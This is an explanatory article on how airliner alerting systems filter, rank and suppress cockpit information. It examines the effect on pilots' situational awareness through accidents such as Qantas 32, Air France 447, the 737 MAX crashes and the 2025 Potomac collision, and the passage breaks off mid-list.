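# Automated information filtering in aircraft cockpits and its effect on pilots' situational awareness

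## What cockpit information filtering is

Cockpit information filtering is the automatic selection of what an aircraft's screens, lights and loudspeakers present to its pilots. The computers of a modern airliner hold far more information than two people can read in flight, including engine measurements, system faults, map layers, nearby traffic, weather, messages from air traffic control, and official notices of closed runways and other temporary hazards. Software selects some of these items, puts them in order and hides the rest. In most aircraft it follows fixed rules written by engineers, but some newer designs use models trained on data. Filtering is meant to save the pilots' attention for what matters at that moment, but it can also hide information they need.

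On the take-off roll of a Boeing 787, each pilot sees speed, attitude, altitude and climb rate on one screen without touching anything. Below them, a small map with a fixed range of 20 nautical miles shows the route, weather, terrain and traffic alerts. Other items appear only on request. According to Sarter (2024), in *Information Management on the Flight Deck of Highly Automated Aircraft*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), hydraulic and oxygen levels are on separate system pages, and the bearing to a radio beacon appears on the larger navigation map only if a pilot selects it from a menu. Some alerts are also withheld temporarily by inhibits, which are rules that block an alert under stated conditions. Once the aircraft passes a set speed, inhibits hold back the lights and tones of many cautions. The reasoning is that stopping a fast, heavy aircraft on the remaining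 runway is more dangerous than taking off with most faults.

### Information automation and its selector

Aviation researchers call the systems that filter cockpit information "information automation". Around 1990, Fadden and Billings distinguished it from control automation, such as an autopilot, and from management automation, which plans the flight. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, which reported to the FAA in 2013, followed Billings in defining it as automation that calculates, manages and presents relevant information to the crew. The group's examples include terrain warnings, moving maps, and systems that change the map's range or remove items from it according to the situation.

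The boundary of this category is less settled. *Flight deck information automation* (2015), a simulator study, excludes any system whose decisions directly affect the aircraft's path or systems. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, a NASA review by Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), allows that information automation may also make some decisions and carry out some actions. A collision alert that gives the pilot a command to climb is close to this boundary, because the pilot still moves the controls but has little left to decide.

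The selector is the part of such a system, either a set of rules or a learned model, that determines what appears, when, and how prominently. It can *suppress* an item. For example, the scale for the glide slope, the radio beam that marks the descent path to a runway, typically stays off the screen until the crew flies an approach that uses it. It can *delay* an item, as when a caution triggered during the take-off roll sounds only once the aircraft is climbing. It can *rank* messages so that the urgent one is at the top of the list, or *group* the consequences of a fault under that fault, for example by listing the pumps that have stopped under the electrical failure that stopped them. It can also *dim* or *highlight* an item, which leaves it in place but changes how strongly it draws the eye.

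*Summarising* replaces detailed information with a shorter version. The 787's head-up display, which projects flight data over the view ahead, has a mode that replaces the moving scales for speed and altitude with plain digits, so a pilot can no longer see at a glance how fast they are changing. Automation can also *choose the page*. On ECAM, the central Airbus system for aircraft status and alerts, the lower screen shows the page for the current phase of flight. KLM UK Training's *Flight Phase Mode (ECAM)* lists seven phases, from pre-flight to post-landing.

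These operations differ in whether pilots can still find the filtered information. A dimmed symbol is still visible, and a low-ranked message may be one scroll away, but nothing on the display shows that an alert was suppressed.

### Push, pull and the dark cockpit

Information that reaches a pilot without a request is called push, and information the pilot requests is called pull. Mosier and colleagues borrow these terms from research on software agents, where an answer that contains more than the user asked for also counts as push. They suggest pushing notifications of changes in the aircraft's systems, the onset of bad weather, and any pilot input that conflicts with the flight plan.

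A weakness of pull is that pilots must suspect information is there before they can ask for it. According to guidance that Sarter reproduces, a pilot using a decluttered display may forget that a hidden item is available and so fail to consider it. Meanwhile, the balance has moved towards push. Participants in Sarter's four group interviews said that crews of advanced aircraft now mostly locate and verify uploaded data, whereas they once typed it in.

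Two people receive all this. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches that path and the systems, usually handles the radio, and speaks up when something looks wrong. They can swap roles between flights, but the captain is in command in either role. The two can check each other only to the extent that they rely on separate information. If one selector feeds both sides of the cockpit, any item it drops is missing from both, and the pilot monitoring has nothing to catch the error with. Separate sources can also cause problems, because they may not match. Sarter's interviewees warned that a captain and first officer can end up with different information because an electronic flight bag (the tablet or fixed screen that carries charts and documents) refreshes at a different rate from other sources.

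Airbus cockpits also follow the convention that no light means all is well. FlightGlobal's *Airbus cockpit/control milestones* describes this "dark, quiet cockpit" as revolutionary on the A300s that Garuda Indonesian Airlines received in 1982. According to Airbus' *A330neo cockpit* (2021), it is still standard, and lights on the overhead panel come on only where the crew has to act. In slides for a seminar with ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, Airbus (2017) said that a pilot reads a panel without white lights as "System is set" and "Fit to fly".

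The convention makes an abnormal state easy to spot. But because an unlit panel means that everything is normal, a panel with a wrongly suppressed light looks exactly like a healthy one. Traditional warning panels usually have a test switch that lights every lamp to check that the bulbs work, but such a switch cannot test whether the rule for lighting them suits the situation.

### What a missing item does to awareness

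Filtering is supposed to protect situational awareness. In the standard account, which the American human-factors engineer Mica Endsley set out in 1995, situational awareness has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A missing item can impair any of them.

Perception is the simplest case. Some traffic displays let the crew hide aircraft far above or below their own. If they set a narrow altitude band, an aircraft climbing towards them from below the band does not appear, and the display gives them no reason to look for it until it enters the band or sets off an alert.

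Pilots can see an alert and still not understand what it means. In September 2007, a starter valve stuck open on an American Airlines MD-82 climbing out of St Louis. A light came on automatically in the cockpit, but the guidance for it was in a handbook that the pilots had to consult themselves. Mosier and colleagues recount from the accident investigation that the pilots were unsure how to interpret the light and did not open the checklist for it. When the engine fire alert sounded moments later, it appeared to surprise the first officer, who had not anticipated that a stuck valve could start a fire.

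A Boeing 737's overrun of a runway at Chicago Midway in December 2005 illustrates the loss of projection. The crew had used an onboard laptop to calculate the landing distance, and the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG cites the accident because the pilots were not fully aware of the assumptions and limitations behind the result. A stopping distance is a prediction, and pilots who do not know its assumptions cannot tell when it no longer holds. US investigators recommended that airlines make sure such computers display their critical assumptions automatically and clearly. Neither this aircraft nor the MD-82 had a learned filter, but people had selected what the laptop and the lamp would show long before the flight.

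### Too much and too little

Showing everything would avoid these losses but demand more of pilots' attention. Sarter cites earlier research showing that with crowded displays, people search more slowly, miss changes, carry a heavier workload and can become confident in wrong judgments. Several manufacturers told the PARC/CAST group that current technology can put enough information on the flight deck to overload a pilot. The crew of Qantas Flight 32 faced close to that much information in 2010, when an engine failure set off a long stream of alerts.

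Clutter depends on more than the quantity of data, though. Moacdieh and Sarter defined it in 2015 as the adverse effect that arises when dense data is combined with poor organisation and many irrelevant items. By that definition, adding a relevant item in a sensible place can improve a display.

Removing information also has drawbacks. Software may remove an item as low priority, and the crew may then need it when the flight stops being normal. Even duplicate information can be useful, since Schvaneveldt and colleagues found in 2000 that redundant presentation helps pilots stay confident in the accuracy of what they read. Leaving the filtering to pilots does not solve much, because in busy moments they may not realise that a display needs clearing or may not have time to clear it. It remains uncertain how large these drawbacks are in today's cockpits. Sarter writes that very little systematic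 data exists on how the newer displays affect the way pilots handle information, and she bases her own assessment on anecdote, interviews and general research on perception.

Tuning a selector does not remove the conflict between leaving out notices that matter and showing ones that don't. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 40 notices apply to a flight and four of them matter. A selector that shows all 40 misses nothing but makes the crew read 36 irrelevant notices. A stricter cut-off that shows only eight might reduce the irrelevant notices to five, but it would then omit one of the four that matter. Recall, the share of needed notices that the selector shows, would fall from 100% to 75%. Unless the selector can separate the two kinds of notice perfectly, any cut-off will leave the crew with irrelevant notices to read, needed notices missing, or both.

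### Why an omission is harder to detect than a false alert

A false alert occurs at a specific time and with specific wording. The crew can compare it with other instruments, and a pilot can file a report that leads an engineer to change the rule behind it. The same is true of a nuisance alert, which is technically correct or nearly so but useless in the situation. Both can cause harm. Early terrain warning systems produced so many of both that some pilots stopped responding to real warnings.

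An omission occurs when the selector does not show an item that the crew needs at that moment. Nothing on the screen reveals the omission, because the screen looks as it does on an ordinary flight. To discover it, a pilot has to learn of the item from a controller, the other pilot, the view outside, or a system page opened out of habit, or else expect the item strongly enough to notice that it is missing.

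That expectation tends to weaken with experience. The PARC/CAST group drew on safety audits of normal airline flights and found that the systems had become so reliable that crews saw little benefit in laborious cross-checks. The crews' own flights supported this view, because failing to cross-check correctly was rarely associated with flight path problems. One airline called the result a "lack of suspicion" and was trying to train crews to be more suspicious again. The findings on cross-checking centre on flight management computer entries and autopilot modes, and the audits do not report how often crews overlook a missing alert. Crews probably have as little incentive to check for missing alerts, or even less, since a wrong entry is at least visible on the screen.

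Designers have the same difficulty, because few pilots will report a message they never knew existed. Reports from service therefore tend to include more complaints about bothersome alerts than about messages that were filtered out.

### From warning lamps to learned assistants

The annunciator panel, the ancestor of today's alerting systems, did very little filtering. It is a block of lamps, each tied to a particular condition, often with a master light to draw attention. The mechanical dials around it were always in view because they were fixed in place. On many large aircraft, a flight engineer also monitored the fuel, electrical and hydraulic systems, so people did much of the filtering.

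Screens changed this because one screen can show different information at different times, so something has to select what it shows. The PARC/CAST group dates the transition to these "glass" cockpits to the early 1980s, when the Boeing 757 and 767 arrived. The Airbus A320 followed later in the decade. Central alerting systems came with the screens, called EICAS on the Boeings and ECAM on the Airbus types.

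To see how far the change has gone, Sarter and an experienced airline pilot used about 7,500 pages of manuals to compare the Boeing 737-500 with the 787. The 737-500, in service from 1990, has both round dials and electronic displays. The 787, in service from 2011, has five large screens that can each show two windows, and pilots can move much of the content between them. After a fault, the 787 displays the right checklist or a link to it, so the crew doesn't have to search a handbook. Yet pilots in the interviews said they found information more easily on older aircraft, where everything had a fixed place.

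Engineers have also tried for decades to build assistants that select information according to the whole situation of the flight. Mosier and colleagues concluded in 2017 that earlier attempts had not produced robust and fully functional systems, but they thought that better sensors, automated reasoning and the surge in digital data made it a good time to try again. Some newer designs use trained models for part of the work, including rankers that score notices by relevance and language models that condense briefings. An engineer can trace a silenced alert to a specific line in a fixed rule, but a trained model's behaviour comes from the examples it learned from, so engineers have to test it to find out what it will leave out.

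## Rules that rank and suppress system alerts

Fixed rules still generate the system alerts on most airliners. Before a sensor reading triggers an alert to the crew, the rules check whether the reading is usable, whether it has passed a limit and for how long, which phase of flight the aircraft is in, and which other alerts are active. Each check removes some nuisance alerts but can also suppress an alert the crew needs.

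### From sensor to crew

The series begins with a validity check, in which a computer tests whether a reading is physically plausible and agrees with readings from duplicate sensors. If the reading fails, the computer discards it, and alerts that depend on it may no longer trigger. The crew may see a failure flag, a mark on an instrument that has lost its data, but not every discarded reading produces one. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), an advisory circular for manufacturers, allows one sensor out of several to fail without an alert, but the failure of an aircraft's only such sensor should produce one.

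The computer then compares a valid reading with a threshold, such as a maximum oil temperature. Some systems also react before a reading reaches its threshold. The ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), the Australian accident report on Qantas Flight 32, describes how ECAM does this on the Airbus A380. When a value starts to drift out of its normal range, ECAM displays that system's page so the crew can watch the trend.

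Many alerts also have a confirmation delay, because turbulence or an electrical glitch can briefly push a reading over its limit. The Boeing 737, for example, has two sensors that measure angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Its AOA DISAGREE alert appears only if their readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. A longer delay reduces nuisance alerts but gives the crew less time to respond to a real fault.

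The next rule, the flight-phase inhibit, suppresses alerts according to the phase of flight. The A380 divides a flight into 12 phases, from when electrical power comes on until five minutes after the last engine stops. Its computers work out the current phase from conditions such as engine state, speed and height, then hold back the alerts that engineers have specified for that phase. An alert can therefore exist in the computer without appearing in the cockpit. The A380's records mark an alert as "calculated" once its conditions hold and as "displayed" once it appears. Collision-avoidance systems have similar inhibits tied to height above the ground.

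The system then ranks the remaining alerts. The US rule on cockpit alerts, the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), defines three levels based on how soon the crew must know about a condition and respond to it. The table lists them beside the nearest A380 levels, as the ATSB describes them.

| Level in the US rule | What the condition requires | Colour in the US rule | Nearest A380 level |
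|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediate awareness, immediate response | Red | Level 3: red, with a sound |
| Caution | Immediate awareness, later response | Amber or yellow | Level 2: amber, with a different sound |
| Advisory | Awareness, with a later response possible | Any except red or green | Level 1: amber, without a sound |

The match is approximate because Airbus bases its levels on the operational consequences of a failure. Within each level, ECAM ranks alerts in a programmed order of priority. If a more important alert arrives while the crew is working through a procedure, ECAM replaces that procedure with the one for the new alert.

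The system also has to deal with consequential faults, where one failure can set off many alerts. An aircraft that loses two hydraulic systems could show a separate message for each, but the procedure for losing both differs from the procedure for losing one. For such cases, the FAA recommends that the system inhibit the individual messages and show a single "collector message" instead, so that the crew follows only the procedure for the double failure.

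In the last step, the system presents the alert visually and by sound. ECAM shows the procedure for a fault and the affected system's page, and the crew works through the procedure. Boeing's EICAS groups short messages by level, newest first within each level, and the crew finds the procedure in a paper or electronic checklist. Pilots can clear cautions and advisories from the EICAS list and recall them later, but cannot clear warnings.

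Sounds need stricter ranking than text because people cannot follow several at once. The FAA advises playing one at a time and letting each finish, unless waiting would delay the crew's response to something more urgent. It gives top priority to time-critical warnings, such as those for wind shear or approaching terrain. Each has its own voice message or tone, so pilots can tell what is wrong without looking at a list.

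### What regulators require

The previous US rule took effect in 1977, and the FAA replaced it because it was written around separate coloured lights. A committee with US, European and Canadian regulators and industry began the revision in 2002, and the current rule took effect on 3 January 2011. Europe published its equivalent on 27 June 2011 in Amendment 11 to CS-25, its certification standard for large aeroplanes. According to a later FAA working paper, the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian regulators still disagreed about failure flags on the main flight display.

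Under the US rule, alerts must give the crew the information to identify a problem and work out what to do, even when several alerts are present. Warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. The design must also prevent alerts that are "inappropriate or unnecessary", which gives manufacturers a legal basis for suppressing them. The circular describes one way of complying that the FAA accepts, but it is not binding.

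The circular recommends inhibiting an alert in three situations: when it could create a hazard by distracting the crew or prompting a response, when it adds nothing useful, and when several consequential alerts can be combined into one. It also says that the same fault may matter more in some phases of flight, so the system may need to raise the alert's level.

The requirements for telling pilots about a hidden alert depend on how it was hidden. If a pilot manually inhibits an alert, the FAA expects a "clear and unmistakable indication" for as long as the alert is inhibited. If a pilot clears a message while the fault persists, the pilot should be able to recall it, and the display or the crew's normal procedures should reveal that messages are stored. When a list is too long for the screen, the guidance calls for a marker showing the number and urgency of the alerts out of view.

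The circular has no matching provision for alerts that the system inhibits automatically. Under its guidance, the manufacturer should document analyses and tests showing that delayed or inhibited alerts do not harm safety. Protection against the system wrongly inhibiting an alert therefore comes mostly from work done before the aircraft enters service, and depends on whether the engineers foresaw the situation. Airbus aircraft partly fill this gap by displaying a "T.O. INHIBIT" memo during take-off, which shows pilots that filtering is on but not whether it is suppressing any alerts.

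Manufacturers must also consider what happens if an alert fails together with the system it monitors. The FAA's guidance mentions a single failure that disables both. This analysis starts from broken components, but an alert can also disappear while its software is working as designed.

### A pump fault and an engine fire during take-off

To see how the steps combine, suppose a twin-engine aircraft has a decision speed of 140 knots. The crew can still stop on the runway up to that speed, but should continue the take-off beyond it. The alerting system inhibits most cautions, but not engine fire warnings, from 80 knots until the aircraft has climbed to 1,500 feet. A hydraulic pump fails at 100 knots, and the left engine catches fire at 145 knots.

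| Point in the take-off | State of the aircraft | What the crew sees and hears |
|---|---|---|
| 60 knots | Everything works | No alert |
| 100 knots | The pump has failed | No alert, because the inhibit is active |
| 145 knots | The left engine is on fire | A red light, a warning sound and a fire message |
| 1,500 feet | Both faults are still present | The fire procedure first, with the pump caution below it |

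If a pump fails at 60 knots during takeoff, the crew sees an amber light and a message, hears a chime, and has plenty of runway left to stop. At 100 knots, the system still detects the fault but delays the caution until the climb.

The system still issues the fire warning because the crew must know about a fire at once. They are already past the decision speed, so they take off and normally start the fire procedure once the aircraft is climbing safely. Some Boeing types silence even the fire bell and hold back the master warning light for a short time after the decision speed, but they still display the written warning.

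At 1,500 feet the inhibit ends and the pump caution appears, but the fire warning stays at the top of the list. Shutting down the left engine also stops the generator and pump it drives. If the failed pump is the one on that engine, the system may list its failure as a result of the shutdown, even though the pump failed before the fire started. This shortens the list but hides the order of events, which might have helped the crew or mechanics find the cause.

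The pump might also recover before the aircraft reaches 1,500 feet. An alert must disappear when its condition ends, so the caution may never appear. This is probably harmless for a brief pump fault, and a maintenance computer may still have recorded it. But the crew would begin the climb without knowing that the pump had been unreliable.

### Qantas 32: more correct alerts than a crew can absorb

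On 4 November 2010, a turbine disc burst in the number two engine of a Qantas A380 climbing out of Singapore. Fragments damaged about 650 wires and the electrical, hydraulic, fuel and flight control systems. The ATSB timed the first ECAM message, an engine overheat warning, at 02:01:08 UTC. Many more followed, and Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's “professional” response* mentions reports of more than 50. Airbus told the investigators that every message matched an actual condition of the aircraft.

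The overheat procedure was to reduce the engine to idle and monitor it for 30 seconds. During that time, the first officer saw a fire warning for one or two seconds. The display then went back to the overheat warning and restarted the 30-second wait. The crew decided to shut the engine down. They tried to discharge both of its fire extinguisher bottles but got no confirmation for either one.

The crew soon began to doubt the alerts. One message concerned the yellow hydraulic system, which takes its power from engines 3 and 4 on the right wing, but the damage was on the left. They opened the engine and hydraulic pages to check whether ECAM itself was faulty. After some discussion, they decided it probably was not and continued with the displayed procedures.

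The fuel alerts caused more trouble. A reset of the fuel quantity computer brought back procedures that the crew had already completed. At one stage they kept the fuel page open for eight minutes while they tried to understand it. They also decided not to transfer any more fuel, because they were unsure whether the fuel system was intact. That decision required knowledge of the damage that was not in the procedure. The second officer had gone into the cabin and seen fuel leaking from the left wing.

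The crew took about 50 minutes to complete the initial procedures, and only then began working out which systems still functioned and whether the aircraft could stop on the runway. They later said that by 03:13, more than 70 minutes after the engine failure, they had begun to understand its overall effect. They landed safely at 03:46 and stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway.

ECAM's ranking gave the crew an order for handling the failures, and the ATSB judged that they performed as a competent team. But neither the ranked list nor ECAM's status page, which lists inoperative systems and limitations, gave them a full picture of what still worked, so they had to go through individual system pages. This left them less attention for other people. Cabin staff tried to report the damage by interphone but got no answer, and the pilots had time only to acknowledge a message from the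 airline.

Five pilots were in the cockpit that day. The ATSB thought the usual two would probably have responded similarly, though they might have stayed in the air longer or dropped less important tasks. The flight therefore suggests that a selector can rank correct alerts and still leave the crew with the slow work of combining them. It is poor evidence that too many alerts cause wrong actions.

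After landing, the damage prevented the crew from shutting down engine 1, which ran for about three more hours. The system enters its final flight phase only after the last engine has stopped, so some alerts that would normally have appeared on the parked aircraft stayed hidden.

### Air France 447: a warning that stopped as the stall deepened

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French investigation authority, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became wrong and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots' control inputs then put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

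After a brief earlier activation, the stall warning started again at 02:10:51 and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. It stopped while the aircraft was still stalled because the nose was so high relative to the airflow that the measured speed had dropped below 60 knots. Below that speed, the A330's computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and the stall warning depends on those readings.

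The validity rule discards angle-of-attack readings at very low measured speeds because the sensor is a small vane that relies on airflow to align it. At walking pace on the ground, the airflow is too weak to do this, and without the rule the vane could set off false stall warnings during taxiing. On Flight 447, however, the extreme stall caused the low measured speed, so the rule silenced a correct warning.

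When one of the pilots later lowered the nose, the measured speed rose above the limit, the angle readings became valid and the warning returned. Lowering the nose is the correct way to leave a stall, but it would have seemed wrong to a pilot who did not understand what was happening, because pushing forward set off the warning and pulling back silenced it.

It is uncertain how much the intermittent stall warning changed the outcome. The crew had not responded effectively to the 54 seconds of warning before the silence and, according to AVweb, never mentioned it aloud. The BEA also cited inappropriate control inputs and the crew's failure to link the lost speed readings to the right procedure or to diagnose the stall. The intermittent warning cannot explain why the stall began, but when it stopped, the pilots lost a cue that could have helped them recognise the stall, and it resumed at a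 misleading moment.

Flying magazine reports that the BEA recommended a review of how the stall warning works at very low airspeeds. One option is to keep an active warning on until a valid reading shows that the stall has ended. That would have kept the warning sounding on Air France Flight 447, but it could prolong a false warning after a sensor failure. A separate check of whether the aircraft is in the air could help distinguish a slow taxi from a stall.

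### AOA DISAGREE: an alert tied to an optional display

Boeing intended the AOA DISAGREE alert to be standard on every 737 MAX, as it was on the previous generation of the 737. But the display software activated it only on aircraft with an optional indicator that shows angle of attack as a number and a dial. Most customers had not bought that indicator, so on their aircraft the two angle-of-attack sensors could disagree by any amount without triggering the alert.

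Boeing said in a May 2019 statement that its engineers had found the mismatch in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. The company concluded in an internal review that the missing alert did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in a later software update. Airlines and the FAA learned of the problem only after a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018. Until then, pilots had no reason to doubt that the absence of the message meant the sensors agreed.

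On the Lion Air aircraft, a replacement sensor on the left side read about 21 degrees too high. The error exceeded the alert's 10-degree threshold and lasted far longer than its 10-second delay. The false reading repeatedly activated MCAS, flight control software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert among the contributing factors in their final report of October 2019.

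Their reasoning concerned maintenance as well as the pilots. The same sensor had given wrong readings on the previous flight, which landed safely. Without an AOA DISAGREE message, that crew could not record one in the technical log, and the mechanics had nothing pointing them directly to the faulty part. The message's benefit on the accident flight is harder to judge. The pilots already faced a shaking control column and alerts for disagreeing speeds and altitudes. The amber message would have identified the source of the trouble but would not have stopped the nose-down commands.

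The FAA made a working AOA DISAGREE alert a condition for returning the MAX to service in November 2020. It also required new flight control software that compares readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors, so a single bad reading no longer activates MCAS.

### The NTSB's recommendations and the 2020 law

After a second MAX crashed, in Ethiopia in March 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had predicted pilots' responses. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise an unintended MCAS command and counter it promptly. The NTSB's report on both accidents, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), found that the pilots had not responded as assumed, and that FAA guidance gave no clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once.

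Boeing's test of the assumption explains part of the gap. In the simulator, its engineers triggered only the nose-down movement. They did not reproduce the faulty sensor reading behind it, which can also shake the control column and set off the speed and altitude alerts. The test therefore measured how pilots handle one clear symptom, while in service the same fault could cause several that seemed unrelated.

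The NTSB issued seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), it called for the MAX to be reassessed, taking into account how all possible alerts affect pilots' responses, and for design, procedures or training to be changed where needed. The NTSB wanted the same for most other passenger aircraft, and a notice to foreign regulators. It also called for "robust tools and methods" to check assumptions about pilots, and for FAA rules that use those tools and methods.

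The last two recommendations are the most relevant to the selector. The first is that the FAA develop design standards for diagnostic tools that make failure indications clearer and put them in a better order, and the second is that it require such tools on transport aircraft. The recommendations also cover indirect indications, which are alerts that a fault sets off in other systems. Such a tool could have grouped the MAX's speed and altitude alerts under a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, but only if it correctly identified the sensor as their common cause. If it identified the wrong cause, it could hide alerts that pointed to a different one.

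Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, the FAA could not certify a new type of transport aeroplane from 27 December 2022 onwards unless its alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew to prioritise their actions. The deadline threatened the two MAX versions still awaiting approval, the 737-7 and 737-10, because the 737 has a master caution light and separate system lights instead of the EICAS used on newer Boeings.

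Supporters of an exemption argued that pilots who switch between versions of the MAX are safer with the same alerting system in each. Opponents argued that consistency would preserve an older design that gives the crew less help in a complex failure. In December 2022 Congress exempted aircraft whose certification applications predated the 2020 act, but it attached conditions for the MAX. Boeing must add another source of angle-of-attack data, calculated from other measurements, and a way for the crew to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings.

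The amended law ties the deadlines to the certification of the 737-10. New MAX aircraft must have the additions starting one year after certification, and airlines must add them to their existing MAX aircraft within three years of certification. The general requirement for newer designs remains in force.

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot require them. In August 2026, the FAA still listed its 2010 circular on alerting as active. In that circular, the FAA already asks manufacturers to evaluate alerts both separately and in combination, but the document predates the 737 MAX accidents and lacks the standards for diagnostic tools that the NTSB requested.

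## Collision alerts and the height at which they are silenced

A collision alert may leave a crew less than half a minute to act, so withholding one can be very dangerous. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on most airliners, issues commands to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close, but it stops giving these commands near the ground. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided near Washington, DC, at a height too low for these commands, and all 67 people on board the two aircraft died. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) concluded that TCAS had worked as designed but was ineffective because of its alert criteria and the heights below which its alerts are inhibited.

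### Traffic advisories and resolution advisories

TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, and their transponders reply with an identity and an altitude. It uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, relative height and rough direction, and to estimate how soon the two aircraft will be closest. In the simplest case, this time is the distance divided by the closing speed, so two aircraft one nautical mile apart and closing at 200 knots will be closest in 18 seconds.

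If the time to closest approach gets short, TCAS issues a traffic advisory. A voice says "Traffic, traffic", the other aircraft's symbol changes shape and colour, and a yellow text caution appears. This is meant to help pilots find the other aircraft by eye, and airlines train them not to manoeuvre on it alone. If the threat grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which commands a vertical manoeuvre such as "Climb, climb". Red and green bands on the vertical speed scale show which rates to avoid and which to fly. Pilots should obey at once, even if a controller has told them to do something else. A traffic advisory is close to a caution-level alert, and a resolution advisory is close to a warning.

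TCAS blocks all resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground during a descent and below 1,100 feet during a climb. It also silences the spoken traffic advisory below 400 feet descending and 600 feet climbing, although the yellow text still appears. Below about 1,100 feet it does not command a descent, and below about 1,450 feet it does not command a steeper descent, presumably to avoid sending the aircraft towards the ground.

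The traffic display shows "TA ONLY" while resolution advisories are off, so pilots can see that they are inhibited. Pilots still need to know when to expect this. The NTSB asked five pilots at the airline involved in the Washington accident about the inhibit heights, and only one gave the correct height for resolution advisories.

### The collision over the Potomac

PSA Airlines was operating American Airlines Flight 5342, a CRJ700 regional jet, from Wichita to Reagan National Airport. As the crew approached from the south at night, the controller asked them to switch from runway 1 to runway 33, which required a low turn to line up. An Army Black Hawk was flying south along the Potomac on a helicopter route that passed close to the approach path for runway 33.

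Almost two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor pilot replied that he had the traffic in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually. The jet was then 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five airplanes approaching in the dark. The NTSB concluded that the instructor pilot had not positively identified the jet. His radio had also not received the word "circling", which would have indicated that the jet was heading for a different runway.

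The table lists the events of the last 30 seconds. One controller handled both aircraft on separate frequencies, so neither crew could hear the other.

| Seconds before impact | Event | What reached the airliner's crew |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | The jet turns towards runway 33 | An automated "500" height callout |
| 26 | A conflict alert starts in the control tower | No direct warning |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew if they see the jet | The question, with the tower's alert audible behind it |
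| 19 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory, with the jet at 448 feet | "Traffic, traffic" |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet | The controller's side of the exchange |
| 15 | The instructor pilot says he has the aircraft in sight | Nothing, because he is on the other frequency |
| 1 | The jet's nose-up controls move sharply | The helicopter itself, probably seen too late |

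The helicopter crew did not receive the instruction to pass behind the jet because one of its pilots pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the key words. The jet was already below 900 feet, so its crew got no resolution advisory.

The traffic advisory the pilots did receive gave no spoken position for the helicopter. To find it, they had to look down at the traffic display, work out where it was and then search outside. The display may not have shown its position either, because when only the lower TCAS antenna detects an aircraft, the display gives its distance and altitude as text without a symbol on the map. The flight recorder does not show whether that happened here. Neither pilot mentioned the advisory. The NTSB thought it unlikely that they made a focused search, given their workload in the final turn.

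The advisory also came close to being silent. The jet was only 48 feet above the height below which TCAS gives no spoken alerts. At its average rate of descent over the next 13 seconds, it would have crossed that height in about six seconds, and an advisory issued after that would have appeared only on the screens.

Investigators later put two PSA crews through a similar approach in a simulator. They told the pilots to look for traffic for five seconds after a traffic advisory and then resume the approach. One captain found himself too high after the search and decided to abandon the landing. Both pilots in his crew rated their workload 7 out of 10, which is not tolerable on the scale used. The other crew kept to the flight path and rated theirs 5 and 4. Two crews are too few for a general conclusion, but the trial shows that an alert at this height can disrupt a landing even without a command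 to manoeuvre.

The helicopter had no TCAS. Its pilots carried tablets with an app that could have alerted them to the jet 48 seconds before the collision. The app had its own inhibit, which silenced spoken alerts below 250 feet, and the helicopter was only 9 feet above that limit. The crew would not have heard a spoken alert anyway, because their helmets could not receive audio from the tablets. Other pilots in the unit told investigators that they did not watch the tablets during low flight on these routes because the flying was too demanding.

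### Why the limits stayed where they were

Engineers set the height limits when TCAS could not reliably detect whether another aircraft was airborne. Aircraft waiting on the ground to depart could set off resolution advisories in arriving aircraft, and a pilot who followed one would have abandoned a safe landing. In a presentation to the NTSB's board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wagner (2026) describes the heights as a trade-off to minimise nuisance alerts.

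Later transponders, known as Mode S, can transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground. TCAS could therefore have ignored many parked aircraft without blocking every command near the ground. But according to the NTSB, the inhibit heights "were never adjusted". The 2018 standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version of TCAS's successor, has the same limits for resolution advisories.

Inertia probably explains part of this. Ground receivers near Washington recorded about 15 resolution advisories a month within 10 nautical miles of the airport between April 2023 and March 2025. That count would not include advisories that the inhibit blocked, so the data showed the burden of alerts but not any harm from withholding them.

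### The causes the NTSB listed

The NTSB listed the inhibit as part of one contributing factor, but it put the FAA's decisions first. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not regularly reviewed the route or the available data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The air traffic system also relied too heavily on pilots to keep their aircraft apart by sight.

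The board named three other causes. The helicopter crew did not effectively keep clear of the jet by sight. One tower controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, and the tower team had no structured way to assess risk as it developed. Under this workload, the team lost situational awareness, gave inadequate traffic information and issued no safety alerts to either crew. The Army had also failed to make its pilots aware of possible altimeter errors, and the crew flew above the route's maximum altitude.

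The limitations of the traffic and collision alerts on both aircraft were a contributing factor. The other contributing factors were:

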